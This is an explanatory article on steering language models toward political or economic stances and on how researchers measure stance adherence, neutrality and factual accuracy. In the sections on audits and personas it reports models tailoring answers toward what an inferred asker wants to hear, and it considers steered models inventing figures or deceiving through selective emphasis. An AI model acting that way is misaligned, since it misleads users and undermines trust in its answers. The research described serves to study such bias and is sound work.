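# Steering language models toward a political or economic stance, and what it does to factual accuracy

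## What it means to give a language model a stance

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People use such models to summarise the news, draft speeches and answer questions about taxes, tariffs and wages. Giving a model a *stance* means getting it to answer from a chosen position, which can be a view on one policy, such as that Congress should raise the minimum wage, or a general outlook, such as a free-market or interventionist one. *Steering* is any deliberate method of moving the model's answers toward that position. The concern is that steering may also make those answers less factually accurate.

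### Where a stance can enter

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation. Inside the model, the text is represented as long lists of numbers, called internal states or activations. These pass through a stack of layers, and each layer turns the lists it receives into new ones. What a layer does to them depends on the weights, billions of numbers that stay fixed while the model is answering. Developers set the weights in training, first on a very large body of text and then on smaller sets of examples and human ratings, which turn the text predictor into an assistant.

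Suppose the text so far is "Raising the minimum wage would mostly", and the model gives "help" a probability of 0.4 and "hurt" 0.3. Someone can reverse that order by changing the preceding text, the model's weights, or its activations while it is computing.

Changing the text a model is given takes the least effort. *Political Plasticity* (Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the user prompt, which is what the person has just typed, from the system prompt, which gives standing instructions for the whole conversation. A system prompt often describes a persona, a character or outlook for the model to answer as. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) points out that a platform can also derive a system prompt from a user's past sessions, without anyone writing it by hand.

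Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, such as a few thousand answers that all favour free trade. Because this changes the model's weights, the stance can persist without any instruction in the prompt. Activation steering usually adds a fixed list of numbers, called a vector, to the activations at some layer, leaving the prompt and the weights unchanged. Bućan and colleagues cite a finding by Kim, Evans and Schein that political ideology corresponds to directions in a model's activations, so moving the activations along one of them shifts the model's stance by degrees.

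*Stance adherence* is how closely a steered model's answers match the intended stance. The baseline for comparison is the model's *default lean*, the position its answers take without steering. *Factual accuracy*, the share of the model's checkable claims that agree with the best available evidence, is separate from stance adherence. So is *balance*, fair coverage of the evidence and arguments on each side, which an answer can lack even if every sentence in it is true.

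*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls a model M "steerably pluralistic" over a set of perspectives A if, given a question x and any perspective a in A to reflect, its answer M(x, a) is consistent with a or follows from it. The definition doesn't require the answer to be true, so a model could satisfy it with made-up figures, whether about steel jobs when playing a committed protectionist or about prices when playing a committed free-trader.

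### One policy question, taken apart

"Should the minimum wage be raised?" is being debated in the United States. After Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, their House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, said the federal minimum needs to go up, according to *Jeffries says minimum wage must "be raised"* (Stanton, 2026). *Workers Push Congress for a $25 Federal Minimum Wage* (McMorris, 2026) describes a campaign for a bill that would raise it to $25 an hour. The question combines a settled fact, a dispute about cause and effect, and a choice between values.

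The current federal minimum wage is a settled fact. It has been $7.25 an hour since July 24, 2009, according to the Department of Labor's *What is the federal minimum wage?*, and only a new law can change it. But where a state sets a higher minimum, the higher one applies, and an employer may pay a tipped worker as little as $2.13 an hour directly if tips make up the rest.

Politicians are often loose with such facts. Stanton quotes Jeffries calling it a disgrace that the minimum wage hasn't gone up "in 20 years", when it has been seventeen. That is ordinary rounding for a politician, but an assistant steered to favor an increase makes an error if it repeats the figure as fact. An assistant steered to oppose an increase also makes an error if it calls the federal rate irrelevant because states set their own, since 20 states still use $7.25.

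The effect on employment is a *contested empirical question*, meaning a question of fact on which competent researchers, or people with rival outlooks, disagree. The true answer depends on the size of the rise, since the effect of a rise to $10 may differ from the effect of a rise to $25, which is more than three times the present rate. Nobody can settle the question by consulting their values.

How to weigh higher pay against lost jobs is a value judgement, and more data would not remove it. In an invented example, a hundred people earn $10 an hour until a new law raises their minimum wage to $12. Five of them lose their jobs, and the other 95 now earn a total of $1,140 an hour, compared with $1,000 for the original hundred. Two people can disagree about this law without either making a factual mistake. One might approve because total pay rose, while the other might object because five people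 lost their jobs, or because the law forbids a $10 job that somebody was willing to take.

If the value judgement is instead held fixed, so that only the group's total pay counts, the law is an improvement if it eliminates 16 jobs (84 people earning $1,008 in total) but not if it eliminates 17 (83 people earning $996). The verdict then depends on how many jobs are lost, which makes the contested middle part the risky one for a steered model. A model with a market-oriented persona can reach its conclusion by openly giving the lost jobs more weight or by quietly reporting more of them. One with an intervention-oriented persona can quietly report fewer. A reader can't tell which happened from the conclusion alone.

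Sorensen and colleagues make a coarser distinction, between "correct" and "reasonable" answers. An answer is "correct" if someone can conclusively verify it or if an overwhelming majority of people from varied backgrounds would agree with it. It is merely "reasonable" if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. The second category combines disputed facts with disputed values, and agreement is a weak test of facts because a large part of the public can believe something false about tariffs, for example.

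### What a stance may change

A stance may determine how much weight an assistant gives to a lost job against a raise, or to the freedom to make a contract against protection from a bad one. It may also determine which consideration comes first and the tone of the answer. It should have less influence on the contested empirical question. A steered assistant can say which reading of the evidence it favours, as long as the studies could support that reading and the answer makes clear that others disagree. The stance should have no influence on what the assistant says about the current rate, whom the law covers, or what a given study found. An intervention-oriented and a market-oriented assistant should therefore give the same answer to "What is the federal minimum wage?", much the same answer to "Do economists agree about the job losses?", and different answers to "Should Congress raise it?"

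The companies that build the models draw roughly this line between factual and value questions. In its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) asks for evidence-based answers to factual questions and, on most moral questions, for context without a verdict. One of its worked examples is whether to raise taxes on the wealthy. The approved answer lists revenue and fairness as arguments for the increase, lists weaker investment and capital flight as arguments against it, and ends by calling the choice a balance of revenue, economic impact and social values. This is even-handed, but it doesn't separate the empirical part from the value part. It mentions that capital flight might happen without indicating how much to expect.

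A developer who builds a product on the model can switch this default off. In another example, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the approved reply to "Do you believe in affirmative action?" starts with a flat no. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) treats truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that only an explicit instruction can override, so that any shift is transparent. In the affirmative action example, the developer who wrote the instruction can see it, but OpenAI acknowledges that the end user may not know about it. OpenAI adds that some forms of intentional deception still break its usage policies.

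Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the corresponding document for the Claude models, allows a business deploying the model to turn off balanced perspectives, for instance in an app for debate practice, but not to have the model give false information that could deceive the user. This rests on a distinction between sincere assertions, which are first-person claims that something is true, and performative ones, which both sides know are not the speaker's own view. A persuasive essay written on request is performative. But Anthropic also counts it as deception to create a false impression through selective emphasis or technically true statements. The same one-sided answer about minimum wages can therefore be acceptable in one product and deceptive in another, depending on whether the reader knows it is performative.

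### Who steers, and why

A publisher may want an assistant that answers in the voice of its editorial page. Parties and advocacy groups want drafts that argue their case, and at least one developer treats that as legitimate work. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes tests in which the model should fulfil legitimate requests, such as creating campaign content, and decline others, such as generating election misinformation. Companies also shape their own products, as xAI has done with its chatbot Grok.

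Social scientists steer models to stand in for people, so they can pilot a survey before paying for real respondents or simulate how a population might react. In one study that Bućan and colleagues review, Batzner and colleagues had six commercial models play the leaders of German parliamentary groups and respond to 418 policy statements. A model that softened a politician's views to be fair would be unsuitable for this work. A researcher simulating a voter with a false belief about tariffs may even want the model to express that belief, so low factual accuracy is not always a defect.

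Users can also give a model a stance. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which people preferred models that reinforced their own views. A user can write one sentence asking for a model that shares their outlook, and a service that remembers past conversations might provide one without being asked.

### Pluralism or one-sided information

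The case for steerable models starts from the fact that people disagree about values and no training procedure can please them all at once. Sorensen and colleagues argue that the usual method, training on human preferences, fits a model to an average person and treats the differences between people as noise. A model that can't be steered from that average is of little use to anyone who doesn't share its outlook. The review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) calls this fixed outlook a "Silicon Valley default" and lists personalisation among the ways to steer away from it. A model could instead present every reasonable view each time, which Sorensen and colleagues call Overton pluralism, but that doesn't much help a student preparing one side of a debate.

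Fisher and colleagues extend the argument from one model to the whole market. Drawing on free speech law's idea that good ideas win out in open competition, they propose "neutrality through diversity", in which people choose among or compare many systems with different leanings. Their formal version requires the variance of the models' answers to a question to exceed a threshold. But variance measures only how much the answers differ, so a market with one accurate model and one wildly inaccurate one would also have high variance.

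The case against steering is that it gives users one side of an issue, in fluent prose that people tend to believe. Bianchi and colleagues connect this to over-trust, the tendency to accept what a model produces without checking. They argue that users may be less likely to examine what a model tells them if it echoes their ideology. Labeling a model as biased may not help much. Fisher and colleagues, who are otherwise sympathetic to biased but transparent systems, cite evidence that models influence people's political decisions even when those people know about the bias. One model also talks with a great many people, so a slight tilt repeated across those conversations could have more influence than any single columnist. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a broadly defined perspective can oversimplify the people it is meant to represent, so a user who asks for "the conservative view" or "the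 progressive view" may get a caricature.

The pluralist argument is strong on the value part of a policy question. Data can't settle how much five lost jobs should weigh, and a model that always weighs them the same way takes that decision away from its users. The argument is much weaker on the facts, where diverse answers mostly mean that some people get wrong ones. It also depends a good deal on whether steered models resemble a free press. Newspaper readers generally know which way their paper leans and can buy another. When Fisher and colleagues wrote in 2025, most models leaned the same way, and developers did not commonly disclose the lean.

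### Why the unsteered model is not a zero point

An unsteered model still has a political stance, because it "must land somewhere", as Bućan and colleagues put it, and every available position is political. Fisher and colleagues note that this includes the moderate view between left and right. Where the middle lies also depends on which views are counted. For the federal minimum wage, halfway between the present $7.25 and the proposed $25 is about $16.13, but including the people who would abolish the minimum altogether lowers the halfway point to $12.50. Saying nothing isn't neutral either, because inaction favours whichever side is already ahead, which here is the side content with $7.25.

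A model's default stance comes from its training text and from people's ratings of its earlier answers, and both can carry a lean that nobody intended. Audits of popular chatbots have mostly put them left of centre, according to a summary of the research by Bianchi and colleagues, though the exact position shifts with the wording of the test. Developers also shape the default deliberately. Anthropic rewards its models during training for treating political viewpoints with equal depth, and it adds explicit instructions on neutrality to every conversation on Claude.ai, so the model has instructions there even when the user has typed none. Aiming for even-handedness is defensible, but it is still the developer's choice. Because answers vary randomly, a model that was neutral on average could still lean in a particular answer.

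Treating a model's default stance as the centre has already misled researchers. Earlier studies disagreed about whether models move more easily to the left or to the right, and Bućan and colleagues trace the disagreement to starting points that were off-centre. The default is also not a standard for accuracy. A steered model that gets more economics questions wrong than its unsteered version has become less accurate, but the unsteered version's answers can also be wrong in ways that favour one side.

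## Measuring how well a model keeps to a stance

Researchers measure how well a model keeps to a stance by estimating its position from its answers and comparing that with the position it was assigned. They estimate the position by giving the model a political questionnaire, rating its free text, or matching its answers to those of a party or a population.

### Questionnaires scored on axes

The Political Compass Test, an online quiz from 2001, asks respondents whether they strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree with each of 62 propositions. It converts the answers into two coordinates between −10 and +10, one running from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian. The quiz's owners keep the scoring rule secret, but Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed it by submitting 372 random sets of answers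 and fitting a linear formula to the resulting coordinates. Each coordinate is a constant plus the sum of fixed point values for the chosen answers.

Only 18 of the propositions affect the economic coordinate, while 43 affect the social one. The remaining proposition, on whether a free market needs curbs on monopolies, affects neither. Because there are so few economic items, each has a large effect. Switching from one extreme answer to the other moves the economic coordinate by 1.11 points on average, compared with 0.47 for a social item. Random answers would typically land about two points from the average on the economic coordinate, so a difference of a point or two between single runs means little.

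The 8values quiz has 70 statements, a neutral option and four axes that run from 0 to 100. If $a_i$ is the answer to statement $i$, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and $w_i$ is the statement's weight on an axis, the score on that axis is in outline

$$\text{score} = 50\left(1 + \frac{\sum_i w_i a_i}{2\sum_i |w_i|}\right)$$

On the economic axis, 100 is fully left and 0 is fully market-oriented. For example, a hypothetical test might have two statements, one supporting a higher minimum wage (weight 1) and one supporting lower business taxes (weight −1). A model that agrees with the first and strongly disagrees with the second scores 50 × (1 + 3/4), or 87.5.

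### Ratings of free text

Few people ask a chatbot to fill in a questionnaire, so other studies rate what a model writes in response to more ordinary requests. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, has three LLM judges place each response on a scale from 1 (entirely on one side) to 5 (entirely on the other), with 3 for neutral or ambivalent text. If $s_k$ is the judges' majority rating of response $k$, and $N$ is the number of responses that aren't refusals, then

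$$\text{lean} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} s_k - 3$$

which runs from −2 to +2.

Human raters are slow and expensive, so researchers mostly use them to check a sample of the LLM judge's work. *Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) had models respond to politicians' social media posts and used a judge to classify the stance of each response. Human annotators found the judge right on 31 of 35 direct replies and 28 of 35 comments written to accompany a quoted post. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), the average score of three LLM judges correlated at 0.626 with the average rating of three volunteers over 100 responses. The judges' scores therefore account for about 39% of the variation in the human ratings. These responses were a hard sample, drawn from the condition in which the judges agreed with each other least.

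### Comparison with recorded answers

Voting-advice quizzes, such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, contain policy statements that the parties themselves have answered. The simplest adherence score for a model playing a party is the share of statements on which it gives the party's answer. But a model can also score low because it doesn't know the party's platform, a problem Bućan and colleagues note particularly for centrist parties.

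Answers vary within a population, so comparing a model with a population means comparing distributions of answers. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) use the Wasserstein distance to compare models' answers with those of Democratic and Republican respondents to Pew Research Center surveys. The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, where work is the share of answers moved times the number of steps each one moves on the answer scale.

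Suppose a survey asks whether to raise, keep or lower the minimum wage. The model's answers split 80/20/0 over repeated runs, Democrats' split 70/20/10 and Republicans' split 20/50/30. To match the Democrats' distribution, a tenth of the model's answers must move two steps, from "raise" to "lower", which gives a distance of 0.2. The distance to the Republicans is 0.9, so the model is closer to the Democrats on this item.

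### How far a model moved and how near it came

Once there is a position for the steered model and one for the unsteered model, the obvious measure is the distance between them. This is the *displacement*. Bućan and colleagues' main measure, *dispersion*, averages it over all the steering conditions. If $\mu_{m,c}$ is model $m$'s average position under condition $c$, $\mu_{m,0}$ its unsteered position and $C$ the set of steering conditions, then

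$$D_m = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \lVert \mu_{m,c} - \mu_{m,0} \rVert$$

The double bars stand for straight-line (Euclidean) distance on a plane whose axes are economics and society. A model that moves 40 points on one axis and 30 on the other has a displacement of 50. *Proximity* is the distance from the steered position to the target, so lower is better. For an economic persona, the target is the end of the economic axis.

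Displacement and distance from the target can rank the same prompts in opposite orders. In Bućan and colleagues' audit of seven models, hardline economic-right prompts moved the models 51.97 points on average, compared with 37.76 for radical economic-left prompts. But the left prompts brought the models closer to their target, leaving them 7.85 points away, compared with 11.48 for the right prompts. Measuring only displacement would therefore make the models look easier to steer to the right.

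The apparent rightward bias comes from the models' starting points. Six of the seven models started on the left half of the economic axis, and all seven started on the progressive half of the society axis. Based on the proximity figures, the average end points were about 92 for the left prompts and 11 for the right ones. On the economic axis alone, a model that starts at 60 would move 32 points to reach the left end point and 49 to reach the right one. If it started at 50 and ended in the same places, it would move 42 points left and 39 right, and the apparent rightward bias would disappear.

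Debevc and colleagues' results for one model, Gemma 3 12B, follow the same pattern. On a scale from −10 to +10, its economic coordinate was −2.73 without a persona, +6.94 with a laissez-faire persona and −7.42 with a Marxist one. The laissez-faire persona moved the model about twice as far as the Marxist one (9.67 points against 4.69), but the Marxist persona brought it slightly nearer its extreme (2.58 points away against 3.06). An audit that reports only the distance moved or only the final position can therefore mislead about which side the model serves better. But the starting point doesn't explain every difference. In Bućan and colleagues' data, authoritarian prompts moved models further along the society axis than libertarian prompts did, and also brought them nearer their target.

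Positions are averages, and an average can hide a lot. A model that always answers "neutral" and one that splits evenly between "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" have the same average. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, avoid this by defining steerability as a shift in the whole distribution of answers. They put $k$ statements of a persona's principles in the system prompt, then show the model other statements and ask whether it would say them. Their index for steering in the positive direction is

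$$\gamma_k^{+} = \frac{W(p,\,p^{+}) - W(p_k,\,p^{+})}{W(p^{+},\,p^{-})}$$

where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, $p$ the unsteered distribution and $p_k$ the steered one. The distributions $p^{+}$ and $p^{-}$ are what the model would produce if every answer went toward the persona or against it. The numerator is the reduction in distance to the target, and the denominator is the full width of the scale. The index runs from −1 to 1, with negative values for a model that moved the wrong way.

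In a simplified example, steering raises a model's share of market-oriented answers from 40% to 70%. The distance to full adherence falls from 0.6 to 0.3, so the index is 0.3. Perfect adherence would have scored 0.6, but perfect adherence to the opposite persona would have scored only 0.4, because the model started closer to it. Like displacement, the index therefore can't be interpreted without the starting point. Miehling and colleagues found off-centre starting points in many of the models they tested, which were small models such as Llama 3.1 8B.

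### Where unsteered models land

Recent studies have measured how far models lean left of centre by default. All six models in Törnberg and Schimmel's study leaned left on the Political Compass and on a shorter Pew quiz. Their answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 57–63% of 1,540 survey items, and on 75–82% of the most partisan ones. Khetan and Khetan (2026), in *PoliticsBench*, had eight models act out political dilemmas and found seven of them left of centre. The exception was Grok, whose average was slightly to the right but not statistically distinguishable from zero. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) cites conflicting evaluations of Grok, one that places it in the left-leaning majority and another in which it is the only right-leaning model of eight. Human raters broadly agree with the questionnaires. In a survey of over 10,000 Americans cited by Khetan and Khetan,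 nearly all of 24 models came out left-leaning.

Some free-text studies find a much smaller lean. When Chalkidis gave GPT 5.4 mini realistic, neutrally worded requests on six contested topics, its average lean was 0.07 from neutral on the scale that runs to 2. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) reports that on 77 of 107 issues in the Swedish election, most of GPT's texts were neutral or ambivalent. Grok mostly wrote purely supportive text on 50 of them, although "supportive" means agreeing with the proposition as worded, whichever side it favours.

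### Wording, order and audience

A model can score near the centre of the Political Compass without responding to the questions. Debevc and colleagues calculate that a model that always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", would score 0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social axis, which looks clearly authoritarian. If the researcher reverses the order of the options half the time and averages the results, the same model scores at the centre and looks moderate. Debevc and colleagues' smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, did score near the centre, but only half of its answers pointed in any given political direction, which is what chance would produce.

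Changes that should make no political difference also move the scores. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, ran 2,693 tests on four small models and found that the phrasing of the prompt had a significant effect. Fine-tuning on text with no political content did too, and in three of the four models it significantly changed the social score for every kind of task they tried. If a model's coordinates move after fine-tuning on free-market essays, comparing it with a copy fine-tuned on neutral text would help show whether the essays' political content caused the change.

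Prompt wording can also distort measurements of free text. Studies often insert a topic into a template, such as "write an essay about X". For climate change, Chalkidis used the supposedly neutral phrase "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which seems to presuppose that the problem is serious. GPT 5.4 mini scored −1.63 when asked for information this way and −0.39 with realistic prompts on the same topic, where negative scores favor climate action, so most of the apparent lean came from the phrase.

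Who appears to be asking matters even more. When Törnberg and Schimmel introduced the asker as a conservative Republican, the share of partisan items on which models were closer to Democrats fell from 70–77% to 14–43%. Introducing the asker as a progressive Democrat raised the share only to 85–93%. A ceiling effect explains part of this asymmetry, since a model at 77% can rise by at most 23 points but can fall by as many as 77.

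Törnberg and Schimmel argue that the default prompt already implies a left-leaning asker. When they asked models which answer the person wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic one 75% of the time under the default prompt, close to the 87% for a self-described progressive. They also note that the models furthest left at baseline moved furthest right for the Republican asker. That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it covers only six models and the shift is measured from the same baseline. But the shift is large and appears in every model, so an "unsteered" position may already include some adjustment to an imagined researcher.

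The usual reply to all this is to ask in many ways. Debevc and colleagues test each model and persona under 300 combinations of language, phrasing, option order and other features. This lets them split the variance of a coordinate $C$ over prompt configurations $s$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(C) = \mathbb{E}_s[\mathrm{Var}(C \mid s)] + \mathrm{Var}_s(\mathbb{E}[C \mid s])$$

The first term is the randomness of the answers to a fixed prompt, and the second is the effect of changing the prompt. Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, shrinks the first term. In the larger models, the second term grew by about as much, so the total stayed roughly flat. A model that repeats the same answer to one prompt may therefore still answer differently when the prompt changes. Even after averaging, changing the language of the test often shifted coordinates by 0.5 to 0.8 points,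 although it seldom changed the order of the personas.

Osman and colleagues ask a model about each post in seven ways and discard the cases where its stance is inconsistent. This gives cleaner results, but they cover only the issues on which the model is most consistent.

### Hedging and refusals

The Political Compass has no neutral option, so a model that would otherwise answer "it depends" has to agree or disagree. 8values does have one. In Bućan and colleagues' audit, Qwen3.6 Max Preview answered "neutral" 81.6% of the time without steering, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did so 6.4% of the time. Radical left prompts cut the average neutral rate across models from 37.93% to 1.92%. Some of the measured shift therefore comes from models taking a side where they had been neutral, rather than switching sides. Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that forcing a single label may exaggerate steerability,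 because it turns a mixed view into a clear one.

Refusals also make a model's stance harder to measure. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) let models write freely about 105 political statements and had an LLM classify the responses. ChatGPT 3.5, an older model, avoided taking a stance 92.55% of the time, compared with 0.42% for the version they fine-tuned to be liberal and 1.66% for the conservative one. Scoring avoidance as neutral would make the original model look like a committed centrist, while excluding those responses would leave only about eight statements from which to estimate its lean. Wachter and colleagues therefore estimate how readily a model avoids answering before estimating the lean of the answers it does give.

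Another option is to retry failed prompts. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) describes resubmitting a failed prompt up to five times and excluding it if every attempt fails. This recovers data, but it counts a model as having a stance even if the model refused five times before answering. Reporting the refusal rate from the first attempt, as that study also does, shows how often the model initially refused.

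### The judge's own lean

LLM judges have a default lean, as other models do. Khetan and Khetan chose three judges with different leanings and gave them texts written to be left-leaning, right-leaning and balanced. On a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left), the left text averaged 50.1, the right text −62.3 and the balanced one 15.5. The judges' scores for the balanced text had a standard deviation of only 1.59. The high agreement between judges that many studies offer as reassurance therefore doesn't rule out a shared bias. Human raters aren't neutral either. Wachter and colleagues cite research by Messer in which people judged political content to be more objective when it was closer to their own views.

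*Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat countries in conflict, checks its scores in several ways. A second judge model from another family rescores everything, both judges rescore some responses with the countries' names hidden, and two people rate 50 pairs without seeing the judges' scores. The study's main conclusions held under these checks. Hiding names works less well for an economic stance, because a judge can't rate an argument for tariffs without seeing that it favours tariffs.

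Researchers can also measure stance without a judge. Debevc and colleagues read the probabilities that a model assigns to the four answer options, rescale them to sum to one, and use them to weight each option's points. This method requires no text interpretation or random sampling, but it returns to forced choice and works only on models whose probabilities are accessible.

The remaining way to deal with a biased judge is to use relative measures. If a judge rates everything 15 points too far left, subtracting the unsteered score from the steered one cancels the error. Bućan and colleagues defend their distances on similar grounds, since these don't require the questionnaire's centre to be in the right place. But subtraction removes only a constant error. In Khetan and Khetan's check, the judges scored the left text 35 points from the balanced one and the right text 78 points from it. Unless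 the right text really was more than twice as extreme, these judges would overstate how far a model had moved to the right. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), the judge instead rates the response from 1 to 5 relative to a left-wing and a right-wing anchor text. This makes the scale explicit, but it works only if the two anchors are equally extreme.

### What adherence scores leave out

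A model can score well on any of these measures while using made-up figures, just as it can meet Sorensen and colleagues' definition of steerability while doing so. A judge rating stance might even prefer made-up figures because they are more forceful, and a questionnaire wouldn't reveal them because it records only the chosen option.

Some questionnaire items count a factual error as a political position. The Political Compass, for example, includes a proposition about astrology. When Debevc and colleagues told models to accept each statement's premise, agreement with the astrology proposition rose in all 12 model variants they tested, by an average of 1.20 steps on the four-option scale. The scoring rule converts that change into political coordinates and doesn't deduct anything for the error.

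## Steering by instructions: system prompts, personas and editorial voice

An operator can write a stance into the system prompt in minutes and remove it just as quickly. The instruction may be a label such as "conservative", a described persona, a list of positions, a style guide, or a set of rules about which sources to trust. Prompts in actual use often combine several of these.

### A prompt for a free-trade newspaper

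An invented newspaper, the *Harbour Courier*, might give its writing assistant these instructions:

1. You write editorials for the *Harbour Courier*, a newspaper that favours free trade.
2. You believe that people should be free to buy from whoever offers the best deal, and that tariffs cost a country more than they bring in.
3. Oppose new tariffs and support trade agreements. Support temporary help for workers who lose their jobs to imports.
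4. Write short, plain sentences. Open with a person the policy affects. Call a tariff an "import tax".
5. Take figures from official statistics and published studies, not from lobby groups.
6. Report findings that go against our view, and say so when economists disagree.

Line 1 is a label, and the model fills in the rest from what its training text associates with free trade. Line 2 turns the label into a persona. Its first half is a value, but its second half is a claim about cause and effect, which the model may repeat about any tariff, including one for which the evidence is mixed.

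Line 3 specifies positions that the label leaves open. A model told only that the paper favours free trade might well oppose help for displaced workers as interference in the market. Line 4 affects balance as well as style. An editorial that opens with a shopper paying more for a washing machine will probably cite different evidence from one that opens with a steelworker.

Line 5 controls which facts appear in the coverage. As written, it excludes lobby groups on every side, but a version that excluded only the steel producers' figures would bias the coverage without mentioning tariffs. Only line 6 requires balance. A protectionist newspaper could use the same six lines with the beliefs and positions reversed and "import tax" replaced by "protection for domestic industry", and it would need line 6 just as much.

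### Labels, descriptions and examples

Telling a model only that it is "left" or "right" works poorly on older and smaller models. Bianchi and colleagues told models to act as a political consultant with one of these positions, then asked them yes-or-no questions about economic and personal freedom. Most models, including GPT-4.1 and small models run on the researchers' own machines, gave nearly the same answers under both labels. Adding a list of the consultant's positions on nine topics made little difference. The clearest exceptions were GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano and the small Gemma 2 2B, whose answers on both economic and personal freedom shifted with the label alone.

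The researchers did produce large shifts when they replaced the instruction with four example political questions, answered as a left-wing or right-wing person would answer them. The shifts were especially large on economic questions and in larger and newer models. The comparison with the system prompt isn't quite even, though, because in the first two experiments the model also saw four non-political sample questions with random answers just before the test question, and these may have diluted the instruction. When the researchers reversed the political questions, so that "yes" became the less liberal answer, most models shifted in unexpected ways, which suggests that some were responding to the format as well as the content.

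A label can also move a model in a direction its writer didn't intend. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), seven open models took the Political Compass Test while playing 200,000 synthetic characters, first as described and then with the words "left-libertarian" or "right-authoritarian" added. The right-authoritarian label moved every model in the intended direction, but the left-libertarian label moved three of the four small models to the economic right. One of them, Qwen2.5 7B, moved 2.83 points right under the left-libertarian label and 1.59 points right under the right-authoritarian one, possibly because Americans often associate "libertarian" with free markets. All three models with 70 billion or more parameters (adjustable numbers) moved left as intended under the left-libertarian label.

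Larger models are easier to steer in other ways too. When the characters had no political label, their answers covered 14–35% of the compass in the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 37–49% in the large ones. Debevc and colleagues found that detailed persona descriptions moved larger models further toward the ends of the economic axis than short labels did, but made no difference in models below 8 billion parameters. This is surprising because a small model presumably knows less about what a label implies, so a detailed description might be expected to help it more. Both studies cover only a few model families, so the pattern may not hold for others.

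A centrist persona can make a model's answers milder without much changing their political lean. When Debevc and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B such a persona, the share of economic items on which it answered "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" fell from 61% to 21%, but the share of its economic answers that leaned left fell only from 71% to 64%. An editor who asks for a centrist voice might therefore get much the same lean in a more moderate tone.

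Models can also adopt the positions of real parties and argue for or against a specific policy when instructed. In the German test by Batzner and colleagues, which Bućan and colleagues review, six commercial models moved toward the positions of the party whose leader they were playing. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, a study led by researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, asked six current models to write that a particular proposal was a good or a bad idea. The models argued in favour in 83–93% of cases when told to support the proposal, and against it in 97–99% when told to oppose it. These figures come from an LLM judge that the researchers had not finished checking against human coders, but it is fairly easy to classify which side a text written to order takes.

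### How much the persona matters

The broadest test of personas on recent commercial models is an audit that Bućan and colleagues ran in May 2026. It covered GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek v3.1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.6 Max Preview. The researchers wrote twelve second-person personas ("You believe...") of 70 to 250 words each. Three leaned economically left, three economically right, three socially libertarian and three socially authoritarian, and each set of three ranged from moderate to extreme. The most extreme left persona treated all wealth as structural theft.

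Seven models each answered the 70 items of the 8values quiz ten times under each of 12 personas and ten times without one, for a total of 63,700 answers. On the economic axis, the persona explained about 88% of the variance in the resulting positions and the model explained 2.5%. On the society axis, the figures were 93% and 0.7%.

Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that the persona's share of the variance is high partly because they designed the personas to span the political range. They argue that the model's low share is a real finding, since a model whose answers did not shift with the persona would have raised it. But more extreme personas reduce the model's share even when the difference between models stays the same. Suppose two models always differ by 10 points. If one persona puts them at 95 and 85 and the opposite persona puts them at 15 and 5, the model accounts for less than 2%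 of the variance. If milder personas put them at 65 and 55, and at 45 and 35, the model accounts for 20%. A newspaper's prompt is likely to resemble the milder personas.

Bućan and colleagues cite an audit of 26 models by Sakhawat and colleagues that had the opposite design and result. It kept the persona fixed and varied the questionnaire, and the choice of model explained more than 90% of the variance. The two findings are compatible because models differ when nobody steers them, but a strong persona outweighs those differences.

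The same persona still moved some models more than others, and this interaction between persona and model accounted for a further 8% of the economic variance. Kimi K2 moved an average of 33 points from its default, and DeepSeek v3.1 moved 24. Moderate personas also had less consistent effects across models than extreme ones. Bućan and colleagues measured how each persona shifted a model's answer to each item, then correlated these shifts between models. The average correlation was 0.34–0.46 for the moderate personas and 0.66–0.81 for the extreme ones. A publisher that switches suppliers therefore can't assume that a moderate prompt will have the same effect on the new model.

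The persona's content moves the answers, rather than simply having a long prompt. A 228-word persona with no political content moved DeepSeek by about 4 points, compared with an average of 38 for the four extreme personas. The audit leaves out much ordinary use. The models picked from fixed options instead of writing editorials, and nobody argued with them, so the audit doesn't show whether a persona lasts through a long conversation.

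### When stronger wording stops helping

Making a prompt more forceful can weaken the stance it is meant to produce. In Bućan and colleagues' audit, five of the seven models (all but Claude and DeepSeek) ended up less far left on the economic axis under the most extreme left persona than under the one a step milder. Bućan and colleagues call this effect saturation.

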